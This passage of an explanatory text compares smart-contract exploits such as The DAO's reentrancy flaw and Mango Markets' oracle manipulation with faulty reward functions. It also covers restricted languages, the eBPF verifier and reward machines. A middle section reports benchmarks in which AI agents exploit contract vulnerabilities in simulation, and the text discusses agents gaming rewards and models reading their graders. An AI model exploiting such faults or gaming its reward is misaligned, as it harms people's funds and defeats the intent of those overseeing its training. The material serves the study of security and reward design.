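Cedar's policies only determine whether a request goes through, but a *smart contract* also determines who gets paid. It is a program on a *blockchain*, a ledger that many computers keep in agreement. The program can hold money, and it pays anyone who meets the conditions in its code. On Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for smart contracts, most programmers write them in Solidity, a Turing-complete language. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports that smart contracts secure more than $100 billion in assets.

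A smart contract is in effect a payoff function, because its code determines what the caller gains from any sequence of calls. Anyone can read the code and look for the sequence that gains the most, testing ideas on a private copy of the ledger without risking money. Smart contracts therefore provide a public record of what happens when capable optimisers search for ways to profit from incentives that someone else wrote.

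### The DAO: two lines in the wrong order

In 2016, investors put about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, into The DAO, an investment fund that consisted of a smart contract. Members could vote on projects or leave with their share. That June, someone used the procedure for leaving to take about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million. The fault, in simplified form, was this:

```
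def withdraw(member):
    amount = balance[member]
    pay(member, amount)        # may run code that the member wrote
    balance[member] = 0
```

A member of The DAO could be another contract, and paying a contract can run its code. That code could call `withdraw` again before the last line set the balance to zero, so the fund paid the same share repeatedly. Programmers call this *reentrancy*. Swapping the last two lines removes the fault.

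The property that failed, "no member receives more than their balance", concerns only the contract and how Ethereum makes payments. A tool can also search the contract's text for functions that update a balance after calling outside code. Oyente, a symbolic execution tool that Loi Luu and colleagues published later that year, detected The DAO's fault. It flagged 8,833 of 19,366 Ethereum contracts for this or other possible faults, though some warnings were probably false alarms. People had missed the fault beforehand, although a founder of the company behind The DAO had told investors that a leading security firm had spent five days reviewing the code.

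The DAO's published terms gave the code priority over any description of it, so the attacker could claim to have followed the rules. Most Ethereum users disagreed and switched to a version of the ledger that returned the money. A minority kept the original ledger, which still runs as Ethereum Classic.

### Mango Markets: a correct calculation on a manipulated price

Mango Markets was a decentralised finance (DeFi) platform, meaning that smart contracts ran its trading and lending services. Users could borrow against assets they held there, up to a limit that depended on current prices. A contract cannot read prices on other exchanges, so it relies on an *oracle*, which the DeFi survey *SoK* (2024) describes as a mechanism that supplies contracts with outside data.

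In October 2022, the trader Avraham Eisenberg drove up the price of MNGO, the token of the trading platform Mango Markets. His contracts on the platform rose in value with the token, and he used them as collateral to borrow about $110 million of other users' money. He later returned $67 million in a settlement, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*.

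The platform calculated the limit as its developers had intended. An invented lender shows why that was not enough. Suppose it lends a fraction c of the reported value of the collateral. A borrower has q tokens that would really sell for v each, and spends k to raise the reported price to p. Borrowing the maximum and never repaying it gains

c·p·q − v·q − k

With c = 0.5, a million tokens and an honest price of $1, a borrower who defaults loses $500,000. If the reported price is $5, the borrower gains $1.5 million minus k, the cost of raising the price. So the lender is safe at that price only if k is more than $1.5 million. That cost depends on how many people trade the token on other exchanges, which no analysis of the contract can establish.

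In 2024, an American jury convicted Eisenberg of wire fraud, commodities fraud and market manipulation. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reported that Judge Arun Subramanian acquitted him of wire fraud in May 2025 and vacated the other two convictions, which left prosecutors free to consider a new trial on those charges. He vacated the convictions because prosecutors had brought the two charges in the wrong district.

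The wire-fraud acquittal depended on whether Eisenberg had told Mango anything false. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, the judge found that the platform had no terms of service, that its "borrow" button created no obligation to repay, and that the software measured the value of the collateral. Prosecutors appealed in December 2025. They argue that "borrow" plainly implies repayment and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep their accounts in good health.

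Supporters of the idea that "code is law" welcomed the acquittal because it seemed to mean that anything the software permits is lawful. The law firm WilmerHale reads it more narrowly in *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025). On its reading, what a platform's software allows can shape what users may expect there, but the court judged the alleged manipulation on other platforms by its effect on the wider market.

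### Which kind of fault costs more?

The DAO had a fault in its code, while Mango had an economic fault, because its rules were safe only under market conditions that an attacker could change. Both kinds are common among past incidents. *Flash Crash for Cash* (2021) examined 20 DeFi incidents. Ten exploited the way several services worked together, and nine of those ten used *flash loans* to manipulate an oracle's price. A flash loan lasts for a single transaction, which is cancelled if the borrower does not repay, so an attacker needs little money of their own. A larger survey, *SoK* (2022), covers 181 incidents and finds that price-oracle attacks were the most common type, at 15%. Few of the 77 academic papers it reviewed dealt with such attacks.

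Dollar totals can give a different impression because a few cases dominate them. *Security Analysis of DeFi* (2022) reports a loss of about $35 million at Vee Finance, whose oracle took prices from a single pool that an attacker could influence. It also reports a loss of about $320 million at Wormhole, which it classes as a contract fault. Popsicle Finance lost about $25 million through another code fault that let people claim the same reward more than once, which resembles the circling loophole in reward functions.

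The two kinds also overlap. *Flash Crash for Cash* notes that two services, bZx and DDEX, were vulnerable to price manipulation because they used an oracle's price without validating it. A tool can find a missing check in the code but cannot determine which prices the check should reject.

Some audited contracts have still suffered large losses. Three reputable firms had independently audited one of the contracts in *Flash Crash for Cash*. Several firms had also audited Balancer, an exchange that lost over $120 million in November 2025 because its code rounded some amounts in the wrong direction. These cases do not show that audits are useless, because when an audit prevents an attack, there is no incident to count. Measuring the effect of audits would require comparing audited and unaudited contracts that hold similar amounts of money.

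### Attacks by AI agents

Until recently, finding a fault in a contract took a skilled person. In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic, published a test of whether AI agents could do it. Their benchmark, SCONE-bench, contains 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent gets a contract's code, a simulated copy of the blockchain and one hour. It succeeds if it gains at least a set amount of money.

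Ten models together exploited 207 of the contracts, with eight attempts each. The models' training data might have included accounts of some of those attacks, so the results on 34 contracts that attackers exploited after the training data ended are more informative. Three models together exploited 19 of these, taking up to $4.6 million in simulation. Two contracts accounted for 92% of that sum. One of them, WebKeyDAO, was vulnerable because its parameters were misconfigured, an error much like a wrong weight in a reward file.

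Exploiting a fault fully required different skills from finding it. On the other large contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus went on to attack every pool of money that had the same weakness. A benchmark that counted only successes would have scored the two runs equally.

Xiao and colleagues also ran two models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known faults. Each model found two new faults, worth $3,694 in simulation. The GPT-5 runs cost $3,476, leaving a profit of about $218. One of the faults was in a function that let users calculate their rewards. Its developers had left out the word `view`, which marks a Solidity function as read-only, and each call changed the caller's balance. A reward function that changes the simulation it measures contains the same kind of mistake. Solidity's compiler can enforce the read-only restriction, but only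 for functions marked `view`.

EVMbench, which OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released in February 2026, separately tests how well AI agents find, repair and exploit faults in smart contracts. OpenAI's announcement puts the number of faults at 117, while The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* puts it at 120, from 40 audits. The best results were 45.6% for detection (Claude Opus 4.6), 41.5% for repair and 72% for exploitation (both GPT-5.3-Codex). The exploitation tasks were a selected subset, so the 72% does not mean that agents can exploit faults they cannot find. OpenZeppelin (2026), a firm that audits contracts, reviewed the benchmark and objected that at least four faults labelled high severity could not be exploited in practice.

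Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, repeated the test with more combinations of model and supporting software. The best detection rate was similar, at 47.5%, but the ranking of models changed considerably. They then collected 22 real attacks that took place after every model they tested had been released. The best agent detected 65% of the faults behind these attacks, and nearly all agents found six of them. But none of the five configurations that attempted complete attacks succeeded on any of the 22.

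The failure of all 110 attempts is hard to reconcile with Xiao and colleagues' finding that Opus 4.5 alone exploited 13 of 20 recent contracts. Differences between the set-ups explain at least part of the gap. Agents in SCONE-bench started with a million units of the network's currency and had a tool that found the best route for each trade. Peng and colleagues gave no hints and required agents to prepare the tokens for the attack themselves. All the models in these tests date from February 2026 or earlier, so current models may well do better.

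The detection scores also do not count false alarms, so an agent that reported every line as suspicious would score well, even though a developer could not use its report. Peng and colleagues recommend agents as a first filter before human review.

### Does limiting the running time help?

Ethereum charges for each operation a contract performs, in units called *gas*. The caller sets a limit and pays for what the contract uses. If the gas runs out, the network stops the call and undoes its effects, so every call ends even though the contract language is Turing-complete.

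This limit makes questions about a single call from a known starting point decidable, but even one 256-bit Solidity number has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, too many to try.

A gas limit also applies to each call separately, while a contract keeps its data between calls. The step-counting reward can be rewritten to take advantage of this. Each call simulates one more step of a machine M and saves M's new state, and the contract pays out once M has halted. Every call is cheap. Yet someone can collect the money exactly if M halts, so no tool can decide for all such contracts whether they ever pay. (Ethereum gives each contract a finite amount of storage, but with 2²⁵⁶ slots, that makes no practical difference.)

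Gas can also introduce faults. In 2016 a contract called GovernMental could not pay out a jackpot of about 1,100 ether because its instructions for clearing the list of creditors, though otherwise correct, took more gas than the network then allowed in one transaction. A time limit on a grader can similarly fail a correct but slow program.

### Proofs and restricted contract languages

Several tools can prove that a contract satisfies a specification. A verifier would have rejected The DAO's contract if given the property "no member receives more than their balance" and an accurate model of Ethereum's payments. For Mango, the natural property is "every loan is within the limit for its collateral at the oracle's price", which the contracts could have satisfied throughout the attack. A better property would use the price at which the platform could sell the collateral, but someone would then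 have to supply a model of the market.

Designers have also created contract languages that leave features out:

| Language | Main restriction | Guarantee | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marlowe, on Cardano | No loops or recursion, and a deadline on every wait | Every contract ends and keeps no money afterwards | On the main network since 2023, but most Cardano applications use more general languages |
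| Simplicity, on Liquid, a network linked to Bitcoin | No loops or recursion | The network can bound a program's time and memory before running it | Live since July 2025 |
| Clarity, on Stacks, another network linked to Bitcoin | No recursion, and loops only over lists with a fixed maximum length | Every call ends, and reentrancy is impossible | The standard language on Stacks since 2021 |
| Scilla, on Zilliqa | No loops or general recursion, and no waiting for another contract's reply | Computations end, and no other contract can interrupt an update | In use since 2019, but Zilliqa added support for Ethereum contracts in 2023 |

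These restrictions directly address faults like The DAO's. In Clarity, a contract cannot call back into one that is still running, so nobody has to check the order of the two lines to rule out this kind of fault. Marlowe goes further by limiting each contract to finitely many steps, so an SMT solver can search all its runs for a payment that might fail. Ilya Sergey and colleagues, who designed Scilla, used the proof checker Coq to show that, across whole sequences of calls, a crowdfunding contract lets backers recover their money if the campaign fails.

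The trade-offs differ between these languages. A Marlowe contract suits a loan or a sale between a few known parties, but an exchange with thousands of changing users does not fit easily into a fixed tree of steps with deadlines. Simplicity can in principle express any function with finitely many possible inputs, but its basic operations are so small that most programmers need another language on top of it.

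None of the four languages would have protected Mango, because a contract written in any of them can use an oracle's price. They also allow ordinary logic errors. In June 2025, ALEX, a trading platform written in Clarity, lost about $8 million through a flaw in how it checked newly listed tokens.

Uptake has been small compared with Solidity, though language design is only one possible reason. Developers choose a network for its users, money and existing tools, and the language comes with it. Bitcoin's script language has no loops, yet it protects more money than any other network's, which suggests that restriction alone does not keep money away. But it mostly expresses one rule, that whoever holds a certain key may spend the coins.

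### How far does the comparison with rewards go?

Attackers and training algorithms both optimise against what the code computes, even where that differs from what its author meant. In The DAO, `withdraw` was meant to let users take their share, and in Mango, "borrow" was meant to describe a loan that the user would repay, but the payoff did not depend on either meaning. A court can still consider a user guide or the ordinary sense of a word after the event, but training has no equivalent step.

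The Mango case also resembles the harder questions about rewards, because the best strategy against the contract's fixed formula depended on the state of other markets, just as the walking robot's best behaviour depended on the ground.

Attackers also look for faults deliberately and can work them out from the code, as they can with a parser. Security incidents therefore make intricate faults in robot rewards look more dangerous than they are, but the comparison is much closer for language models that can read their graders.

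Attackers face financial limits that agents in training do not. An attack has to earn more than it costs, and a contract cannot pay out more than it holds. Xiao and colleagues found that attackers' takings depended mainly on how much money a contract held and did not correlate meaningfully with the complexity of its code. A fault worth a few dollars may stay unused for years. An agent spends nothing to exploit a fault in its reward, so training can amplify even a small advantage into the agent's main behaviour.

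Contract code is usually public, so defenders can search it too. The faulty rewards calculator put money at risk, but an independent rescuer recovered it before anyone stole it. Reward code and its failures often stay inside one team, which is one reason there is no comparable count of faulty reward functions.

Faulty rewards are easier to repair than faulty contracts. Help Net Security's *Open-source benchmark EVMbench tests how well AI agents handle smart contract exploits* describes contract code as permanently deployed and running autonomously, and reversing The DAO's loss required a change to the ledger. Some contracts do allow intervention, and Mango's operators changed the platform in response to Eisenberg's trades. In *SoK* (2022), 56% of the attacks took more than one transaction, which could leave defenders time to react. A designer who notices a faulty reward can stop training,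 correct the code and start again from an earlier version of the agent. Noticing the fault may be harder than noticing a theft, though, because its only sign may be a high score, whereas a theft is obvious to the people who lost money.

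## Why do restricted languages acquire general-purpose features?

Restricted languages often face pressure to add features because their users eventually need something the language can't express. Scilla faced this pressure before Zilliqa added support for Ethereum contracts. Designers can add the missing feature, which means extending the checker too, or they can keep the language small and let programs use code that the checker doesn't examine.

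### eBPF: from no loops to kernel functions

eBPF, a language for programs that run inside the Linux kernel, has done both. The kernel is the core of the operating system, so a faulty program there can crash the whole machine. A *verifier* therefore examines each eBPF program before it runs. It follows the program's possible paths and rejects the program if it might access forbidden memory or run forever.

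When eBPF arrived in 2014, a program could have at most 4,096 instructions and could only jump forward, so it could not loop and had to end within 4,096 steps. Programmers who needed a loop copied its body once for each iteration. In *A different approach to BPF loops*, Corbet (2021) calls this tiresome for short loops and impractical for long ones.

In 2019, kernel 5.2 let the verifier examine up to a million instructions per program, and kernel 5.3 allowed bounded loops. These changes made the verifier more complicated. According to Starovoitov, in *Merge branch 'bpf-bounded-loops'*, it had to step back through instructions it had already examined, keep track of constants that a program stores temporarily, and evaluate more kinds of comparison. The new check also rejected some valid loops because of where their jump instructions stood, according to a copy of the kernel's history kept by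 OpenBMC, a firmware project.

The verifier simulates a loop pass by pass, so a loop with 20 instructions and 1,000 passes takes 20,000 simulated instructions. If another loop repeats it 1,000 times, the total is 20 million. That is over the verifier's limit of one million, so it may reject the program even though it is safe. The limit guarantees that the verifier itself stops. When laarmen (2019), in *Bounded loops in BPF for the 5.3 kernel*, asked whether anyone had proved this, another reader replied that it always stops after a million instructions.

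Kernel 5.17, released in 2022, added a function called `bpf_loop`. The program supplies the loop's body and the number of passes, and the kernel runs the loop. According to eBPF Docs, it allows about eight million passes. The verifier no longer has to simulate each pass, because the kernel controls when the loop ends. Corbet reports that one program took nearly 30 seconds to verify with an ordinary loop and 0.15 seconds with `bpf_loop`. This extension made programs easier to check because it gave the verifier information that previously had to be derived from low-level instructions.

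In 2023, kernel 6.4 added *iterators*, which step through a range of numbers or a collection of kernel objects by calling kernel functions. Starovoitov wrote in his merge notes that developers can add new kinds of iterator without changing the verifier. But the verifier has to assume that each iterator eventually runs out of items.

Ordinary loops remain a problem for the BPF verifier. *Loops handling by BPF verifier and what should we do about it?* (Zingerman, 2025) lists crude widening and missing bounds on loop counters among its weaknesses. *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier* (Zingerman, 2026) proposes analysing ordinary loops without simulating every iteration.

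The verifier can also approve an unsafe program if it has a bug. In 2021, the security researcher Manfred Paul exploited an error in how it calculated the range of 32-bit numbers, which let an ordinary user take control of a machine. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) warns that the verifier's size and frequent changes make it increasingly hard to keep correct.

### Queries, configuration files and permissions

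SQL, the standard language for database queries, gained recursion because many records form hierarchies. Suppose a table lists each employee's manager. Without recursion, a query can find everyone up to three levels below a director by combining the table with itself, but it can't follow a hierarchy of unknown depth. The SQL:1999 standard added queries that refer to their own results. Increment's *It doesn't have to be Turing complete to be useful* (2018) points out that this made SQL Turing-complete, so a query may now run forever.

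Polar, a language for access permissions, needs recursion for similar reasons, for example to let users read a document if they can read the folder that contains it. But in Oso's *Is Polar Turing-Complete (and why I hope not)?*, the company behind Polar proves that every query stops. Polar has no arithmetic and can't join pieces of text, so its rules can only combine values that already exist. With M kinds of facts, N values and at most K values per fact, there are at most

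M · Nᴷ

possible facts. Each pass through the rules has to add a new fact, or the evaluation ends. With 10 kinds of facts, 1,000 values and two values per fact, the limit is 10 million facts. Recursion is therefore safe in Polar, but would not be if its designers also added addition. The proof doesn't secure Oso's target of answering each query within 5 milliseconds, though. Polar allows up to five values per fact, which raises the limit in this example to 10¹⁶.

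Configuration files often grow because one setting depends on another. Increment describes a Java server with two memory limits, one for the whole server process and a smaller one for the data its program creates. An engineer who changes the first has to remember to change the second. A script can calculate the second from the first with one subtraction, but a scripting language allows far more than that. According to Increment, engineers have had to work hard to find out why such a script produced a particular setting. Increment recommends a language with arithmetic and loops over existing lists but no unbounded loops.

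### Reward machines with counters, stacks and more

Reward specification has grown in much the same way. Reward machines have finitely many states, so Toro Icarte and colleagues noted from the start that they can't reward an agent according to how many times it has reached a place. Later versions remove this and other limits:

| Addition | Example task | What it can express | Effect on checks |
|---|---|---|---|
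| Counters | See A any number of times, then B, then C equally often | With two counters, anything a program can compute | No tool can always tell whether the machine ever pays |
| One stack | Find a treasure and retrace the route | Deterministic context-free languages | Equality stays decidable, but not whether one machine accepts everything another does |
| Distances | Visit objects by the shortest route | The same stages, with graded rewards | The shortest route is optimal only for some reward values |
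| Conditions in linear arithmetic | Visit rooms defined by coordinates | Finitely many stages, with continuous measurements | Solvers can still decide them |
| A monitoring language | Go any distance north, then the same distance south | Stored values, counting and comparisons | Decidability is an open question |
| Time limits | Reach a place within a given period | Tasks in signal temporal logic | The reward may not match the formula exactly |

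The counting task comes from *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023). Their machine adds 1 to a counter for each A, subtracts 1 for each C, and gives a reward when the counter returns to zero. Two counters can simulate any program, including the step-counting reward. For training, Bester and colleagues limit the length of a run, which also limits how high the counters can go. If runs last at most 1,000 steps and each step adds at most 1, two counters have about a million possible combinations of values. A tool can then check them all, but its results hold only for runs up to that length.

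Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, chose a more modest extension. In their maze task, the machine places each move on a stack and removes it when the agent makes the opposite move on the way back. With up to 20 moves in four directions, the stack can have about 1.5 trillion different contents. An agent that sees only the top of the stack has five cases to consider (four directions or an empty stack), which is enough for the maze. They provide a procedure for checking whether a partial view is enough for other tasks, but in practice it also requires a limit on the stack's size.

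Adding distances brings back the circling loophole in a new form. Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Numeric Reward Machines*, describe a machine that pays r whenever the agent gets closer to a target and R when it arrives. An agent can step back and then forward again to collect another r, at the cost of receiving R two steps later. With one target and a discount factor of γ, taking the shortest route is best only if

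r · γ < R · (1 − γ²)

For R = 1 and γ = 0.9, r must be below about 0.21. The original machine gives a reward only on arrival, so any positive R favours the shortest route. A solver can check the inequality once someone has derived it.

Levina and colleagues also tried a reward of minus the distance to the current target. Agents took the shortest route to one target, but not when they had to visit two or three in order. Levina and colleagues leave the cause for later work. A likely cause is that once the agent reaches the first target, it is penalized for being far from the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, moving back and forth next to the first target forever gives a total penalty of about 15 points, while going on to a second target 20 squares away gives about 100. Large rewards for finishing solved the problem in their experiments, which fits this explanation.

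Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, specify rewards in a full language for monitoring software. A specification can store any distance the agent went north and require it to go the same distance south. The monitor can therefore have infinitely many states, so standard tabular learning algorithms are no longer guaranteed to find the best policy. They leave open which questions about these specifications are decidable. Their examples already increase, decrease and test a stored number, and two such numbers would probably be enough to make some important questions undecidable.

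*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) adds clocks and a memory entry for each part of the formula that the machine has to track separately. It guarantees a lower bound, not equivalence between reward and formula. *FORM* (2025) uses first-order logic to make machines more expressive and easier to transfer between tasks.

### How one function can undo a guarantee

Suppose a restricted language allows only weighted sums, and a designer writes

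r = 0.7 · p + 0.3 · f(s)

where p is progress, between 0 and 1, and f is a Python function of the state s. If f also stays between 0 and 1, so does the reward. If f can return a billion, the reward can reach about 300 million, however carefully the designer has checked p. If f reads a clock, the reward depends on the clock, and if f never ends, neither does the reward program. A property of the whole thus depends on the worst function it calls. Even if each of 20 functions independently has a 99% chance of being free of faults, the chance that all of them are is only about 82%.

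Pointers to Python functions in robot reward files are escape hatches of this kind, and so are labelling functions, such as the vision-based ones in *RM-VLM* (2026). In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) discuss an earlier, even more permissive design, whose conditions and rewards could be arbitrary functions of everything the agent had done so far. They point out that a suitable reward function makes the reward machine itself unnecessary.

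Evidence from eBPF also suggests that the code that programs call deserves attention. In *eBPF Security in the Wild*, Chen, Ming and colleagues (2026) studied flaws recorded in kernel fixes, automated test reports and public databases. Most concerned the runtime, where programs interact with kernel functions and data, and fewer the verifier or the compiler. Some of this difference may reflect where people look for flaws, because the automated testing in the study mostly found a narrow set of runtime faults.

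### Ways to contain escape hatches

A designer can require every outside function to declare what it reads and what it may return. In the weighted sum, declaring that f reads only speed and torque and returns a number from 0 to 1 is enough to prove the reward's bound without examining f, as long as something enforces the declaration. The eBPF verifier uses similar declarations to check whether a kernel function may write to a given area of memory.

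Such declarations do not catch every bug. *Heimdall* (2026), a tool that translates eBPF programs into Rust, found nine bugs in real programs that the verifier had accepted, and developers acknowledged and fixed eight of them. The verifier confirms that a kernel function is allowed to fill an area of memory, but not that the program checks the result before using that memory. One program that recorded shell commands also sent out leftover data resembling kernel addresses after every short command observed.

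A wrapper can enforce a function's declared range and a time limit at run time. Some of Corbet's readers asked why eBPF doesn't count instructions as a program runs and stop it at a limit, which would remove the need to predict whether the program will end. Others objected that counting would slow down code that people use for its speed, and that the verifier would still have to check memory access.

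Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, built a system that relies more on run-time checks. Programmers write in a safe subset of Rust, whose compiler checks memory use, and a timer stops programs that run too long. In their tests, Rex was no slower than eBPF. They evaluated speed and ease of use, but not whether Rex leads to fewer faults. Users also have to trust the Rust compiler.

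Rust marks code that escapes its safety checks with the word `unsafe`, so reviewers can find and count each use. Rex bans `unsafe` in extensions and keeps it in a shared library. A robotics project could similarly list every outside function its reward files use and require a review before adding another. This shows reviewers where to look, but doesn't ensure that they check the code well.

Cedar's developers require a proof for each new feature. Krug and Neider apply a similar rule to reward machines. In their reward machines, conditions refer directly to measurements such as coordinates, but only in a logic where a solver can always decide whether a condition is satisfiable. The solver can then check that no two conditions conflict and that every input satisfies at least one. For example, "x < 3" and "x > 3" fail the second check because neither covers x = 3. The formal rule against conflicts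 covers only conditions that lead to different states, so a designer should also check for overlapping conditions that lead to the same state but give different rewards.

No published test measures how many faults any of these methods prevents in reward code. The closest evidence is the eBPF results. *Heimdall* found bugs that had passed a strict check of declared interfaces, which supports combining methods.

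### When the language is too weak

Keeping a language small also makes extra work for developers. Jia and colleagues found 72 changes in popular eBPF projects where developers had to rewrite a safe program because the verifier rejected it. In 27 cases they split up or simplified a program that exceeded the verifier's limits. In 22 they changed the source so that the compiler would produce code the verifier accepts, and in nine they worked around bugs in the verifier. One program for speeding up a data store needed only two parts in principle, but its developers had to divide it into seven.

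Such changes can make code harder for people to read without making it safer. The error messages don't always help. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) reports that the verifier may stop far from where its proof first failed. When a tool pointed out that place, a language model repaired 38 of 75 rejected programs on the first attempt, up from 22.

A weak language can also push logic out of the specification and into other code, as when Cedar's users calculate attributes in their own applications. Krug and Neider make a similar complaint about ordinary reward machines, whose users have to write a labelling function for each environment and keep extending it for new tasks. If a designer needs to count parcels but the machine has no counter, the designer can count them in the labelling function and pass the machine a proposition called "enough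 parcels". The machine still passes every check, but the count is now in Python. A machine with a counter would be more powerful but easier to audit, because the count would be part of the specification.

Krug and Neider's arithmetic conditions have the same advantage. They make the language more expressive, but they also move logic out of an unchecked function to where a solver can examine it. Before rejecting a feature, a designer should therefore ask where users will put the logic instead.

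Designers often need the extra power only for convenience. In the main experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, the agent saw a number N, visited B and C, and then had to visit D exactly N times. N never exceeded 10, so a finite machine with 33 states could have specified the task. Writing those states by hand would be tedious, but a tool could generate them from the shorter specification and a stated maximum for N. Designers could then write in the more expressive language and run the usual checks on the finite machine, as long as training never used a larger N.
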